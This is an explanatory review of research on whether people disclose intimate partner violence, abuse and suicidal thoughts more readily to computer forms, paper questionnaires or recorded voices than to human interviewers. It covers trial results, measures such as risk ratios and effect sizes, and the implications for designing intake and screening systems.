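# Do people disclose sensitive harms more readily to machines than to humans? The evidence, and what it means for AI reporting and intake

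## Why people hold back, and how disclosure is measured

Many people who have been abused, assaulted or harassed, or who are thinking of suicide, tell nobody who could help them. Hospitals, police forces, universities and employers have tried for decades to make telling easier, partly by removing the human listener. A patient might answer questions on a tablet before seeing the doctor, or an employee might fill in a web form at home. Since 2023, a chatbot may also take the person's place, usually one built on a large language model, an AI system trained on large amounts of text. The hope is that people will tell a machine what they would not tell a person. Researchers have tested this for more than half a century, mostly with forms and recorded voices, and any judgement about chatbots has to start from their results.

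A *sensitive harm* is an injury or danger that people are reluctant to talk about, such as sexual assault, child abuse, harassment or suicidal thoughts. *Disclosure* means telling someone or something about it, whether prompted or not. A *report* is a disclosure made to a body that is expected to act on it. An *intake system* consists of the forms, software and staff that receive, record, sort and pass on reports.

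Much of the research concerns intimate partner violence (IPV), which is physical, sexual or psychological abuse by a current or former partner. The definition varies between papers. *Effectiveness of ICT-based intimate partner violence interventions* (El Morr and Layal, 2020), a review of 25 studies, includes stalking, while *Embedding Technological Tools Into Screening for Family Violence in Antenatal Care* (2025), on the views of Australian midwives, includes financial harm. Two surveys can therefore produce different numbers of victims even if no respondent hides anything.

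### Answering, volunteering and reporting

Disclosure covers three different acts, and studies often merge them. A woman may answer yes when asked, by a nurse or on a screen, whether her partner hits her. She may raise the abuse without being asked. Or she may file a report, knowing that other people will act on it.

*Assessment of Patient Nondisclosures to Clinicians of Experiencing Imminent Threats* (Levy, Scherer and colleagues, 2019) gives the best indication of how much patients withhold, though it combines different kinds of nondisclosure. Its two online surveys asked 4,510 US adults whether they had ever kept depression, suicidal thoughts, abuse or sexual assault from a clinician. Among people who had experienced at least one of these, 47.5% of the younger sample and 40.0% of the older one had withheld something. The figure was 42% in both samples for abuse and 37 to 38% for suicidal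 thoughts. But a patient would count as having "avoided telling" whether they lied in answer to a doctor's direct question, never raised the subject, or hid the abuse from one doctor and told the next. The percentages are also rough because the samples were volunteers from online panels.

Experiments that compare disclosure to people and to machines mostly study how people answer questions rather than file reports. Often nothing follows from the answer, because the question is part of a survey. Some clinical studies come closer to reporting. Lenert, Rheingold and colleagues (2024), in *Electronic Health Record–Based Screening for Intimate Partner Violence*, tested a private questionnaire on the examination-room computer, combined with an unobtrusive alert to the clinician, who might then act on the answer. But the patient was still answering a question that someone else chose to ask. A person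 who files a report has to start the process and accept what follows, so findings from questionnaires may not apply to reporting.

### Fear of judgement and fear of consequences

Most of the reasons people give for staying silent involve a fear of judgment or a fear of consequences. They worry that the listener will think less of them, blame them or pity them, or they worry about what other people will do once they know.

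Levy and colleagues let participants tick every reason that applied. Embarrassment was the most common, at 73% of the nondisclosures in the younger sample and 71% in the older. Not wanting to be lectured or judged was next, at 66% and 53%. Participants ticked wanting to avoid a difficult next step, such as taking antidepressants or seeing a therapist, for 62% and 51%, and not wanting the information in their medical record for 57% and 53%. Levy and colleagues class the medical record reason under stigma, with embarrassment, but it fits at least as well under consequences, with avoiding a difficult next step, because a record outlasts the visit and people the patient has never met can read it.

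Disclosure can have much worse consequences than a therapist's appointment. *Intimate Partner Violence Screening in an Obstetrics Clinic* (2024) lists several reasons patients hold back: stigma, fear of losing custody of their children, fear of retaliation by the partner, economic dependence on him, and distrust of doctors and the criminal law. *Recognising and Responding to Suicide-Risk Factors in Primary Care* (2024), a research review, reports that men feared immediate hospitalisation if they disclosed suicidal thoughts, while young people feared losing their privacy. One study in the review describes patients weighing stigma, judgement and hospitalisation against the support they might gain.

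Replacing a person with a machine removes the first fear at most. *Tools for the identification of victims of domestic abuse and modern slavery*, a 2024 systematic review, found seven studies in which fully computerised screening seemed to help people disclose stigmatised matters. Participants in one of them spoke of shame about the abuse and said they had disclosed partly because they saw computers as non-judgemental. That explanation is plausible, but it doesn't help a woman who is afraid of losing her children, because the same social worker may read her answer whether a person or a machine asked the question.

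A machine may not remove even the fear of being judged, because someone who knows that staff will read her answers can feel judged in advance. A device can also add to the fear that others will find out, because it keeps a record. Schober, Conrad and colleagues (2015), in *Precision and Disclosure in Text and Voice Interviews on Smartphones*, raised both possibilities before their experiment. Texting spares people the interviewer's immediate reaction, but they may worry that others will later find their answers on the phone, on a synced computer or in the service provider's database. This is a practical worry for a woman whose partner checks her phone.

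One objection to this argument is that people at a keyboard sometimes behave as though disclosure had no consequences. *Self Disclosure on Computer Forms* (Weisband and Kiesler, 1996) lists several explanations for greater candour on computers, including an illusion of privacy and an impression that the answers "disappear" into the machine. If that is what happens, the screen does lower the second fear, that of consequences, but only because the person has misjudged her risk, which is the same as before. An intake system that gained extra reports this way would be getting them from people who did not understand the risk they were taking. The proper way to separate the two fears is through experiments that vary what people believe will follow from an answer, which are discussed later.

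### How researchers compare one mode with another

The *mode* is the way the questions are asked. Physicians began using computers to take medical histories in the 1960s, and psychiatric interviews were among the first uses. Weisband and Kiesler recount that researchers soon said patients liked the computer interviews and answered honestly. The number of modes has grown since then. An interviewer can ask questions in person or by telephone. In *self-administration*, people answer alone, on paper or on a device. A recorded voice can read the questions over the telephone. In audio computer-assisted self-interviewing (ACASI), the person hears the recorded voice through headphones and answers on a device. A virtual interviewer is an animated figure that asks questions aloud and reacts to the answers, while a chatbot holds a conversation with the person.

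To compare modes, researchers usually assign people to them at random, so that each group should have about the same number of people with something to hide. Any large difference in the answers then comes from the mode. Schober and colleagues randomly assigned 634 iPhone users to four modes and asked them all the same 32 questions from US social surveys. About a quarter spoke with a human interviewer, about a quarter texted with one, and the rest spoke or texted with an automated system. People disclosed more by text than by voice, whether the interviewer was human or automated. Comparing only a typed chatbot with a human voice would not have shown whether texting or automation made the difference.

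Researchers running such an experiment don't know the true answers, so they rely on an assumption about *social desirability bias*, the tendency to give answers that make one look good. They assume that people hide embarrassing things and seldom invent them, so the mode that draws more admissions must be more accurate. Survey researchers call this the "more-is-better" assumption. Schober and colleagues rely on it explicitly, counting more reported drinking or more sexual partners as better data because earlier research found that embarrassing answers were more likely to be true.

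The presumption that more disclosure means more accurate disclosure sometimes favours human interviewers. *Effect of face-to-face interview versus computer-assisted self-interview on disclosure* reports a trial with 368 African American women at a US nutrition programme for mothers and young children. The odds that a woman reported any partner violence in the past year were about twice as high with an interviewer as on a computer. Anyone who treats higher reporting as more accurate when computers produce it has to do the same here.

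### Checking the answers against the truth

In *Social Desirability Bias in CATI, IVR, and Web Surveys*, Kreuter, Presser and Tourangeau (2008) surveyed recent university graduates about their academic careers, including potentially embarrassing details. Unlike most such studies, theirs could check the answers against records, in this case the university's own. They randomly assigned the graduates to a telephone interviewer, an automated telephone system or a web form. The web form drew more admissions than the interviewer, and more accurate ones, with the automated telephone system in between. In this survey, the results supported the presumption that more disclosure means more accurate reporting.

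Because the files had records for everyone, Kreuter and colleagues could also examine who failed to respond separately from who responded falsely. This distinction matters because a survey mode can appear to produce more honest answers only because different people complete it. If graduates with poor marks hang up on an interviewer but complete a web form, the web form will show more poor marks even though nobody has become more honest. *Nonresponse error, measurement error, and mode of data collection* uses an alumni survey with the same three modes to look for a trade-off between nonresponse error and measurement error, and describes earlier evidence of such a trade-off as sparse.

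False denials remained common in every mode, including the better-performing web form. The study also asked about bad grades, which are much less serious than partner violence. Few graduates could have feared much more than embarrassment, so the study tested the modes' effect on embarrassment but hardly on fear of worse consequences. Researchers also have no equivalent of the registrar's file for checking reports of partner violence.

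Other researchers have found that the presumption can fail. Höglinger and Jann (2018), in *More is not always better*, gave 6,505 online workers a dice game with a two-dollar prize and an opportunity to cheat, then asked them whether they had played honestly. They asked some workers directly and others through one of several techniques that use a random element to hide each person's answer. The most promising of these was the crosswise model, in which a respondent sees a sensitive question and a harmless one together and says only whether her answers to them are the same or different.

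Suppose the harmless question is whether her mother's birthday falls in January or February, which is true for about one person in six. Nobody can tell from "the same" whether this respondent cheated, but the researcher can still work out the share of cheaters in the whole group. If *p* is the known chance of a yes to the harmless question and *s* the share of people who reply "the same", then

share of cheaters = (*s* + *p* − 1) / (2*p* − 1).

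If nobody had cheated, five in six people would say "the same" because their answer to both questions would be no, and the formula would give an estimate of zero. If two thirds say "the same", the estimate is 25%.

In the version of the game where players predicted a die roll privately, so that no one could catch them, about a quarter cheated. Höglinger and Jann could estimate this because an honest player wins one time in six. Only 10% of the cheaters admitted it when asked directly, compared with 28% under the crosswise model. The crosswise model's overall estimate of about 15% cheating was also closer to the truth than any other technique's, but the model classed 10.7% of the honest players as cheaters. Among 100 players, 25 of them cheaters, it would count about 7 of the cheaters and 8 honest players, so more than half of its "admissions" were false. The direct question would count only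 two or three of the cheaters, but it produced no such false admissions.

In the other version of the game, the computer recorded the roll, and players could guess that it did. Cheating fell to about 5%, which direct questioning measured correctly. The crosswise model overestimated cheating by 8 percentage points, with a false admission rate of 11.9% among honest players.

Höglinger and Jann could not establish the cause, though they suspected confusion. A confused player who clicks at random says "the same" half the time, and for a group of such players the formula gives a cheating rate of 50%. If 22% of the honest players had clicked at random, that alone would have produced a false-admission rate of 11%.

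*False Positives and the „More-is-Better“ Assumption in Sensitive Question Research* (Wolter and Diekmann, 2020) lists similar cases. The crosswise model produced an estimate that 8% of one sample had received a donor organ. Researchers had chosen that question because the true figure was practically zero. The item count technique, in which people say how many statements on a list are true of them but not which ones, produced an estimate that 12% of respondents had been invited to dinner by the Prime Minister of Singapore.

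These failures occurred with indirect techniques, not with plain questions on a screen. For plain questions about something almost everyone would rather deny, it is still fair to assume that more disclosure means more accurate disclosure, and the graduates' records support this. The assumption is less reliable when the procedure is hard to follow, or when some people would boast of what others hide, as with men's and women's reports of how many sexual partners they have had. It may or may not hold for a chatbot that rephrases questions and interprets free text, and only a check against known cases would show whether it does. A survey that errs in both directions may still give a usable total, because the errors partly cancel, but an intake system acts on individuals, and an error about one person does not offset an error about another.

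### Effect sizes and risk ratios

Researchers report the difference between two modes in one of two ways. When the outcome is a score, they use an *effect size* (d), which is the average in one mode minus the average in the other, divided by the spread of individual scores (the standard deviation). For example, if patients admit an average of six symptoms to a computer and five to an interviewer, and the standard deviation is four, d is 0.25. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. If the scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.25 means the average patient at the computer admits more symptoms than about 60% of interviewed patients. Weisband and Kiesler pooled 39 studies of computer forms and found that people disclosed more on the computer, with a d of 0.33, or 0.21 after removing six outliers.

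For yes-or-no outcomes, the usual measure is the *risk ratio*, the share who say yes in one mode divided by the share who say yes in the other. In the trial by Lenert and colleagues, clinics switched in random order from oral screening to the private computer questionnaire. The questionnaire identified 1.5% of patients as having suffered partner violence in the past year, compared with 0.1% for oral screening, a risk ratio of 15.

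This very large ratio needs careful reading because the 0.1% is rounded, and the true ratio could lie anywhere between about 10 and 30. In absolute terms, the gain is 14 more patients in every thousand. The clinics also changed the privacy, the asker and the alert to the clinician all at once, while the share of patients screened rose from 45% to 65%. And a method that finds violence in only one patient in a thousand is hardly screening for it, so a computer will look very good by comparison. The next example has a far smaller ratio but a larger gain, because the human side of the comparison worked better.

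### An example with 250 women

Chang, Dado and colleagues (2012), in *How Obstetric Care Providers Ask Their Pregnant Patients about Intimate Partner Violence*, studied 250 pregnant women at their first visit to a hospital clinic. The women first received a computer questionnaire, which 247 completed, and immediately afterwards had a recorded visit with a doctor, midwife or other provider. The providers asked about partner violence in 244 of the visits. On the computer, 85 of the 247 women (34%) disclosed it, compared with 67 of the 250 (27%) in person, a risk ratio of 1.28, or about 76 more women per thousand.

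El Morr and Layal add that 60 women did both. The rest follows by subtraction:

| | Told the computer | Did not tell the computer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Told the provider | 60 | 7 | 67 |
| Did not tell the provider | 25 | 158 | 183 |
| Total | 85 | 165 | 250 |

Ninety-two women told at least one of the two. The three who did not complete the questionnaire count here as not having told the computer. The sources differ slightly from this table. Both the review and the slides in which Chang and colleagues presented the study say that 24 women told only the computer, although 85 minus 60 is 25. The slides also give percentages for these 24 women that would fit a group of 28. These discrepancies do not change the overall finding, but the exact counts are uncertain. The review is also imprecise about what the study found. It counts the study among three that found computer screening "as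 effective as" the usual method, then cites it for high disclosure by computer.

The second description is more accurate. The 60 women who disclosed with both methods don't help us compare them, so the evidence comes from the 32 who disclosed with only one, who split 25 to 7. If neither method had an advantage, a split that uneven would occur in about one in 500 studies.

We can estimate how many of the 250 had suffered violence with an old method that ecologists use to count fish in a lake. Of the 67 women who told the provider, 60 also told the computer, or about 90%. If the same share of *all* the women who had suffered violence told the computer, then the 85 who did so are about 90% of the total, and the total is 67 × 85 / 60, or about 95. By this estimate, only three women told neither.

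The estimate that only three women told neither the computer nor the provider is hard to believe. The calculation assumes that the two methods miss women independently, so that a woman who keeps silent with the provider is no more likely than any other to keep silent at the screen. Fear of consequences breaks that assumption. Suppose 30 women told neither because they were afraid of losing their children. The true number would be 122, but the figures used in the calculation would not change, so the estimate would still be 95. The estimate is too low whenever women who keep silent with one method are more likely to keep silent with the other.

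The order of events probably also lowers the estimate. A woman who has just typed yes may find it easier to say yes again to the provider, which enlarges the overlap and shrinks the estimate. The effect could be the opposite if she feels that she has already told the clinic and need not repeat it. The questions also differed. In 48 visits the provider asked only indirectly, for example "Are you safe at home?", and Chang and colleagues did not separate past violence from current. A woman who left a violent man years ago could tick yes on the computer and truthfully tell the provider that she was safe. She would then be counted among the 25 even though she had hidden nothing. On balance, though, 95 is most likely an underestimate.

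In-person questioning also varied. Disclosure was 2.9 times more likely when the provider asked more than one question. Five of the seven women who told only the provider had seen one who built rapport while gathering information, whereas about nine in ten of those who told only the computer had seen one who mainly exchanged facts. These groups are tiny, and talkative patients may make providers warmer. Still, the computer's lead in this clinic may have been partly due to hurried questioning by providers, in which case better staff training could also have narrowed it.

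## Choosing between an interviewer, a paper form and a computer form

An organisation with a fixed list of questions can have a member of staff ask them, hand out a paper form or set up a computer form. Switching from an interviewer to a computer removes the interviewer and also puts the answers into a machine. Comparing paper forms with computer forms helps to separate the two effects, because neither involves an interviewer. If people disclose as much on paper as on a computer, the gain comes from removing the interviewer, and a clinic can get most of it for the cost of photocopying a form.

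### Taking away the interviewer or adding the computer

Weisband and Kiesler separated these two comparisons in their analysis of 39 studies published between 1969 and 1994. The average effect size was 0.62 in the 15 comparisons of a computer with a face-to-face interview, and 0.20 in the 30 comparisons of a computer with a paper form. This means the average person at a computer disclosed more than about 73% of the people who faced an interviewer and 58% of those who filled in a paper form. Subtracting one average from the other suggests that paper would increase disclosure by about 0.42 over an interviewer, so roughly two thirds of the computer's advantage over the interviewer would come from the interviewer's absence. This estimate is crude because only six of the studies made both comparisons, and the rest differed in whom they asked and what they asked about. The overall average of 0.33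 combines both comparisons, so it is a poor estimate of either.

The effect was larger for sensitive questions (0.35) than for others (0.16). Weisband and Kiesler counted a question as sensitive if casual acquaintances wouldn't normally discuss its subject, and many of the sensitive measures were psychiatric tests. The effect was also larger for medical and psychiatric patients than for students or other adults. That fits the idea that people hold back most from those with power over them, although patients at the time may have known less about computers.

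The effect shrank over the years, but not steadily. It was 0.63 in studies published up to 1982, 0.28 in those from 1983 to 1986, 0.44 from 1987 to 1991, and lower again from 1992 to 1994. The effect was no smaller among students, who knew computers best (0.29), than among other adults (0.16), which counts against the explanation that people became more careful with computers as they got used to them. Weisband and Kiesler also point to early software, which often gave people no way to go back and change an answer, so an admission that someone would have crossed out on paper stayed in the data. Some of the early gain may therefore have been disclosures that people wanted to take back.

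Gnambs and Kaspar (2014), in *Disclosure of sensitive behaviors across self-administered survey modes*, compared only computer and paper surveys. They used 460 effect sizes from 48 samples and 125,672 people, mostly teenagers and young adults. People made about 1.19 times as many admissions on computers as on paper. If 10% of people admit something on paper, about 12% would admit it on a computer.

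The differences between topics matter here. The ratio was 1.29 for sexual behaviour and 1.17 for drugs, alcohol and tobacco, but only 1.07 for what Gnambs and Kaspar call victimisation, which covers physical abuse, sexual abuse and suicide plans or attempts. The plausible range for victimisation is 0.96 to 1.20, so the computer may have had no advantage. The computer's advantage generally grew with the sensitivity of the topic, judged by how often people skip the question. Sexual abuse is among the most sensitive topics in the data, yet the advantage there was much smaller than the trend predicted. One possible reason is that a computer relieves some of the fear of being blamed for something like taking cocaine, but a person who has been assaulted may be more afraid of what others will do next.

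Gnambs and Kaspar also left out every study in which researchers could link answers to a named person, because earlier work had suggested that computers make no difference once people are identifiable. Most intake systems need a name, or at least a way to reach the person. So the best statistical evidence for computers over paper comes from studies with a level of anonymity that few of these systems can offer.

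In Gnambs and Kaspar's American samples, the predicted ratio was 1.61 when people answered alone and 1.18 when they answered in a group, such as a classroom. Adding a recorded voice made no difference to disclosure, with predicted ratios of 1.36 with audio and 1.40 without. This is surprising because ACASI's reputation owes much to an early study by Turner and colleagues (1998), *Adolescent Sexual Behavior, Drug Use, and Violence*. Its sample was 1,711 American boys and young men with an average age of 17, and they reported more drug use and sexual behaviour with ACASI. Danielle Fincher cites the result as showing more disclosure than in face-to-face interviews in *Effect of face-to-face interview versus computer-assisted self-interview on disclosure*, her 2013 thesis on the women at the US nutrition programme. But Gnambs and Kaspar include the study in their analysis, which admitted only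 comparisons with paper. So the young men were probably more open with a computer that used audio than with a paper form, and the study doesn't show how much of that was due to the voice. The audio also lets people who read poorly answer in private.

People may disclose more on a computer than on paper because they think others are less likely to see their answers. Gnambs and Kaspar describe an experiment in which people thought the two equally anonymous but the computer more confidential in this sense. Anyone nearby can read a completed paper form on a clipboard, while a computer usually clears each answer from view.

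### What happened when a nurse asked three times

In *Self-administered questionnaire versus interview as a screening method for intimate partner violence* (2010), Kataoka, Yaju and colleagues randomly assigned 328 pregnant women at a Tokyo hospital to a paper form or an interview with a nurse. Both groups got the same seven questions at three points in the pregnancy. Over the three rounds, 29.4% of the women given the paper form screened positive for partner violence, compared with 19.4% of those interviewed by a nurse.

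These figures are rates of positive screens, not of abuse. A woman screened positive if she scored at least two points out of 14, which she could do by answering that she and her partner "sometimes" had difficulty settling arguments and that he "sometimes" yelled at her. In an earlier validation, about one in five women who had not been abused screened positive. But false positives should be about equally common in both groups, so they should not account for the difference between them.

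Kataoka and colleagues list how many women scored positive at each combination of rounds, and adding these up gives the number for each round:

| | First round | Second round | Third round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interview (165 women) | 27 | 10 | 13 |
| Paper form (163 women) | 38 | 36 | 26 |

In the first round, the difference in disclosure between the paper and interview groups was modest and could have been chance. By the second round, disclosure had hardly changed in the paper group but had fallen by almost two thirds in the interview group. Some decline was to be expected in both groups, because the first round asked about the past twelve months and later rounds asked only about the weeks since the previous one.

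The most likely reason is what happened after a woman disclosed abuse. If she told the nurse, she got a conversation about her safety, a card with a hotline number, and an offer to report the abuse to the police or a support centre. If she disclosed on paper, she could pick up the same card, but nobody started a conversation. The conversations may have helped stop some of the violence, though Kataoka and colleagues doubt it could stop so quickly. They think some women became reluctant to keep admitting the abuse. Others may have felt they had already told the nurse and didn't need to repeat it. If reluctance is the main cause, the interview's weakness in this clinic had less to do with the nurse's presence than with how she responded to a disclosure. Disclosure might decline in the same way with a paper form or a tablet that led to the same conversation.

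Of the women interviewed by the nurse, 68% said they were "very comfortable" with the questions, compared with 61% of those who filled in the paper form. The interviewed women may have said this out of politeness, but the result suggests that a service can't judge how much people are holding back by asking whether they felt at ease.

Kataoka and colleagues also offer cultural reasons, including a strong Japanese norm of keeping family matters private, and practical ones. Women often came to the clinic with their partners, and the interviews sometimes took place in a room partitioned into cubicles, where others could overhear spoken answers but not written ones.

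### What the pooled trials show

The Tokyo trial took place in one clinic, and larger trials have had less clear results. MacMillan, Wathen and colleagues (2006), in *Approaches to screening for intimate partner violence in health care settings*, reported one of the few trials to compare all three modes. They randomly assigned days or shifts at six Canadian emergency departments, family practices and women's clinics to an interview with a doctor or nurse, a paper form or a computer form. Of 2,602 eligible women, 141 refused to take part. According to Kataoka and colleagues, the amount of violence women reported did not differ significantly between the modes, but women preferred to fill in a form themselves.

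Hussain, Sprague and colleagues (2015) pooled the trials on partner violence using *odds ratios*. An odds ratio compares the odds of disclosure in two modes, where the odds are the number of people who disclose divided by the number who don't. Disclosure was about equal in interviews and on paper forms, with a ratio of 1.02. For computer compared with paper, the ratio was 1.23, with a plausible range of 0.92 to 1.64. Simms, Kanengoni and colleagues (2026), in *Effect of data-collection method on reporting of common mental disorder symptoms*, say this result comes from two North American trials. Judging by its title, one of those trials used an audiotape.

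Hussain and colleagues report in their abstract that the computer had a 37% advantage over an interviewer, but this looks like a slip. Their odds ratio of 0.63 compares the interviewer with the computer, so the odds of disclosure were 37% lower with the interviewer. That makes the odds 59% higher with the computer (1/0.63 = 1.59). But the plausible range for this inverted ratio is 0.77 to 3.2, so the computer might have reduced the odds by about a quarter or tripled them.

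Hussain and colleagues conclude that computers lead to more disclosure of partner violence. That conclusion is too strong for their data, because all three of their ranges include no difference. It's still a reasonable guess, given that earlier studies on other sensitive subjects also suggest that people disclose more to computers. The result for paper is harder to reconcile with the other evidence. Weisband and Kiesler's averages imply that people should disclose clearly more on paper than to an interviewer, and in Tokyo they did, but across the pooled trials paper made no difference. This may be partly because of what happened to the forms after people filled them in, as the Zimbabwean trial discussed below helps show.

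### How much of a large gain comes from privacy

Comparisons with a clinic's previous method show much larger differences. In the South Carolina trial by Lenert and colleagues, the private computer questionnaire found past-year violence in 130 of 8,895 patients (1.5%), while the old method found it in 9 of 17,433 (0.1%), a ratio of 28.

In the old method, which Lenert and colleagues call oral screening, a nurse or medical assistant used their own judgement to fill in a checklist, with entries such as unexplained injuries or a caregiver who degrades or threatens the patient. Staff did not ask the patient standard questions, so a patient with no bruises and a quiet manner would screen negative. The 0.1% therefore mostly measures how often staff noticed something, while the 1.5% measures how often patients said yes when asked.

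In the new system, a reminder in the electronic record prompted the medical assistant to screen the patient. The assistant sent other adults out of the room and switched the computer to a mode that let the patient answer three questions alone. If she reported violence, the system alerted the clinician. Only the reminder's effect can be estimated separately. Completed screening, by either method, rose with it from 45% to 65% of visits, a factor of 1.44. If detection rose in proportion to screening, the reminder accounts for a factor of about 1.4 in the 28-fold increase in detection, leaving a factor of nearly 20 for the questions and the privacy together.

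The trial can't show how much of the remaining gain came from privacy and how much from asking directly, because no group of patients heard the same three questions aloud, but other studies allow a guess. In the example of 250 pregnant women, where both providers and the computer asked, the computer found about 1.27 times as many cases as the providers. In Tokyo, the paper form found 1.5 times as many as the nurse. If privacy had a similar effect in South Carolina, most of the remaining gain, a factor of 13 or more, came from asking patients directly. A clinic that relies on staff impressions could probably get much of this improvement by asking three plain questions, whether aloud, on paper or by computer.

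Even so, the new system missed many people. Patients completed the private questionnaire in only 28% of the visits for which the system assigned it. The 1.5% rate is also far below the 5.9% of US women who report partner violence in a year, according to the survey that Lenert and colleagues cite. Of the 111 patients it identified who went on to a short risk assessment, 55 scored as at very high risk of future physical harm.

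A weak baseline makes the computer look better in smaller studies too. El Morr and Layal report a study of 50 participants in which 81.8% of women disclosed through a computer programme, compared with 16.7% under usual care. Usual care meant whatever the staff happened to do.

The Crime Survey for England and Wales has asked about domestic violence both aloud, with an interviewer typing in the answers, and in a module that respondents then complete themselves on the laptop. *Mainstreaming domestic and gender-based violence into sociology and the criminology of violence* compares the estimates for 2011/12, which were 185,000 victims from the spoken questions and 702,000 from the self-completed ones, or 3.8 times as many. Privacy probably explains much of the gap, since people answer at home, where others may overhear. But the two sets of questions also differed slightly, so wording may explain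 some of it.

### Who reads the form, and when

Among recent trials, the one by Simms and colleagues bears most directly on the choice between paper and computer. In 2022, the researchers studied 1,240 health workers in Zimbabwe who came for a free health check in tents on hospital grounds. They randomly assigned each workday to either paper or ACASI. Workers who had ever been married or lived with a partner answered questions about 13 kinds of partner violence at any point in their lives.

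The tablet drew about twice as many reports as the paper form. The results table gives 41.1% with ACASI and 20.8% on paper, while the abstract gives 40.6% and 22.4%, apparently after a further statistical adjustment. Both differences are much larger than the 1.07 that Gnambs and Kaspar found for victimisation.

The paper form in Zimbabwe was not private, which probably explains most of the contrast. The worker ticked her answers and handed the sheet to a research assistant, who scored it on the spot. The form had a study number instead of a name, but the assistant could see whose answers they were. On the tablet, each answer disappeared as she moved on, and the final screen showed the assistant four yes-or-no results, one of them for partner violence. The assistant therefore learned in both groups whether the worker had reported any violence, but only the paper form showed which of the 13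 things she had reported.

If hiding those details doubled disclosure, people may care a great deal about whether someone watches them admit to a particular act, even when the bare fact becomes known anyway. The increase may also have come partly from the tablet's recorded voice, its novelty, or the help that staff said many participants needed with it. Simms and colleagues could not rule out that some of the additional reports were false, though they think it unlikely.

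The increase was mostly in reports of emotional violence, which rose from 18.9% on paper to 34.8% on the tablet, and physical violence, which rose from 8.8% to 15.9%. Reports of severe physical violence were 9.2% in both groups, and the difference in reports of sexual violence (6.9% on paper, 8.3% on the tablet) could be due to chance. The programme referred people to an outside organisation for these last two kinds of violence. There were only 19 reports of severe physical violence on paper and 33 on the tablet, so the study could have missed a real difference. People who have suffered the worst violence may also have reasons for disclosing it or staying silent that a tablet doesn't affect. In either case, a doubling of total reports doesn't necessarily mean that a service will hear from twice as many people in grave danger.

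The result for mental health was weaker. Among workers who used ACASI, 19.4% had a score that suggested a common mental disorder such as depression, compared with 14.1% on paper, and the difference just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Staff used the wrong method on seven workdays, and when Simms and colleagues grouped those days by the method staff should have used, the evidence of a difference disappeared. About the same share of workers received counselling in both groups.

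### When people tell an interviewer more

The clearest exception is Fincher's study of low-income African American women in Atlanta, who disclosed more partner violence to a research assistant than on a tablet. In person, 44% reported some violence in the past year, compared with 28% on the tablet. The relative gap was even larger for sexual violence over the same period, at 10% compared with 3%.

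Frazier and Yount (2017), in *Intimate partner violence screening and the comparative effects of screening mode*, report the same pattern for all seven of their measures of partner violence. Their data almost certainly come from the same survey as Fincher's, so this should not be counted as a second exception. They studied 639 African American women at nutrition clinics in 2012, and Fincher's survey recruited the same number of African American participants across its two clinics.

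Fincher attributes the difference to rapport. The research assistants were trained to ask about violence, spoke with each woman in a private room and could show interest and sympathy. Fincher also suggests that women using the tablet may have doubted its confidentiality, read poorly or hurried to finish. The questionnaire included two pleasant items, which asked whether the partner had explained his side of a disagreement or suggested a compromise, and whether he had shown respect for the woman's feelings. In person, 95% of the women said yes to at least one of these for the past year, compared with 80% on the tablet. Few women would be ashamed to say that their partner had shown them respect, so this gap is some evidence that women hurried through the tablet form.

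We can use this to estimate how much hurry could explain. To bring 95% down to 80%, about 16% of the women at the tablet would have to have tapped "no" throughout. That would lower the figure for violence from 44% to about 37%, but the actual figure was 28%, so tapping through would account for 7 of the 16 percentage points. The calculation also covers women who truthfully said no to everything because they had had no partner that year, which matters because 47% of the tablet group described themselves as single, against 33% of the interview group. Something else must explain the other nine points, and rapport is a good candidate.

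Frazier and Yount's wider results also suggest that hurry doesn't fully explain why women reported less violence on the tablet. They compared 39 sensitive matters and name only 11 on which women reported more in person: the seven on violence, two on tobacco and two on reproductive health care. If women had simply rushed, reports on most of the others should also have fallen. But the tablet may have made women more candid about drugs and sex, which would have cancelled the effect of rushing.

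Two other studies also found more disclosure to an interviewer. *Tools for the identification of victims of domestic abuse and modern slavery* describes a Portuguese study in which women were more likely to disclose face to face. The researchers speculated that Portuguese women prefer a personal approach when talking about bad experiences, but the review mentions no test of this idea. In *ACASI and face-to-face interviews yield inconsistent estimates of domestic violence*, Rathod, Minnis and colleagues (2011) found that women in India reported less domestic violence through audio computer-assisted self-interviewing (ACASI) than to an interviewer. Simms and colleagues note that only 7% of these women had ever used a computer. Many probably needed someone beside them to work it, which would have removed the privacy that ACASI is meant to provide.

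The interviewer's role is a more testable explanation for the different results than culture or rapport, which can fit any result. Japanese reserve could explain why women preferred paper to a nurse, and Portuguese warmth could explain why women preferred a person. In Atlanta, the interviewer was a research assistant who gave the woman a brochure and had no part in her care. In Tokyo, she was a nurse at the woman's own clinic who might raise the subject again or offer to call the police. Women may find it easiest to tell a stranger who listens well and does nothing afterwards. If so, the Atlanta result would not carry over to a clinic's own staff, and Fincher warns that patients may respond to their providers differently than to researchers.

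Sometimes, though, people disclose more to a professional because their answer will lead to action. *Using Qualitative Methods to Validate and Contextualize Quantitative Findings* cites a study in Malawi in which adolescent girls were more likely to report having had sex to a nurse before a test for sexually transmitted infections than to an interviewer or in ACASI. The girls could see why the nurse needed to know, and they may have expected the test to reveal the truth anyway.

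### Designing a form for structured questions

Anyone choosing a mode should first work out who can see or hear the answers as people give them. This seems to matter more than whether the form is on paper or a screen. A sealed envelope would have changed the paper group's situation in Zimbabwe, and researchers in Nepal have used them. In *Interpersonal violence and suicidality among former child soldiers and war-exposed civilian children*, they read the questions aloud while each participant marked a card with pictures and was given an envelope to seal it in. A more recent Nepalese study, *Associations between attitudes accepting of wife abuse and emotional abuse* (2026), used a colour-coded form of ACASI that women completed alone in a private room with a tablet and headphones. Both methods can work for people who do not read well.

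The questions should name specific acts. Fincher cites research showing that women are more likely to say yes to questions about slapping or punching than to questions about "abuse". The form should also let people go back and change an answer, which early computer programs often did not allow. This may reduce the number of disclosures, but an intake system should not act on an admission that the person tried to withdraw.

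"Prefer not to answer" should be recorded separately from "no". In the South Carolina trial, 90 questionnaires had a yes to the question about being hit or otherwise hurt by someone at home, and another 54 had "prefer not to answer". For the question about whether a former partner was making the patient feel unsafe, the numbers were 68 and 63. Some of the patients who preferred not to answer surely had nothing to report and disliked the question. But a system that counts them all as "no" will miss people who came close to disclosing harm.

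Asking once is also not enough. Of the 48 women who scored positive on paper in Tokyo, 10 did so only in a later round, because the violence was new or because they had not been ready to mention it. A couple of harmless items, like those about respect and compromise in Atlanta, can show whether people are reading the questions. If far fewer people say yes to them on the tablet than in person, the form is too long, too hard to read or too easy to tap through.

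A service can use more than one mode. In the clinic with 250 pregnant women, each method found some women whom the other missed. El Morr and Layal describe a programme in which nurses or other visitors brought a tablet on home visits around the time of birth, and the tablet helped them connect with the women. A woman can answer on the screen first and then decide how much to say aloud.

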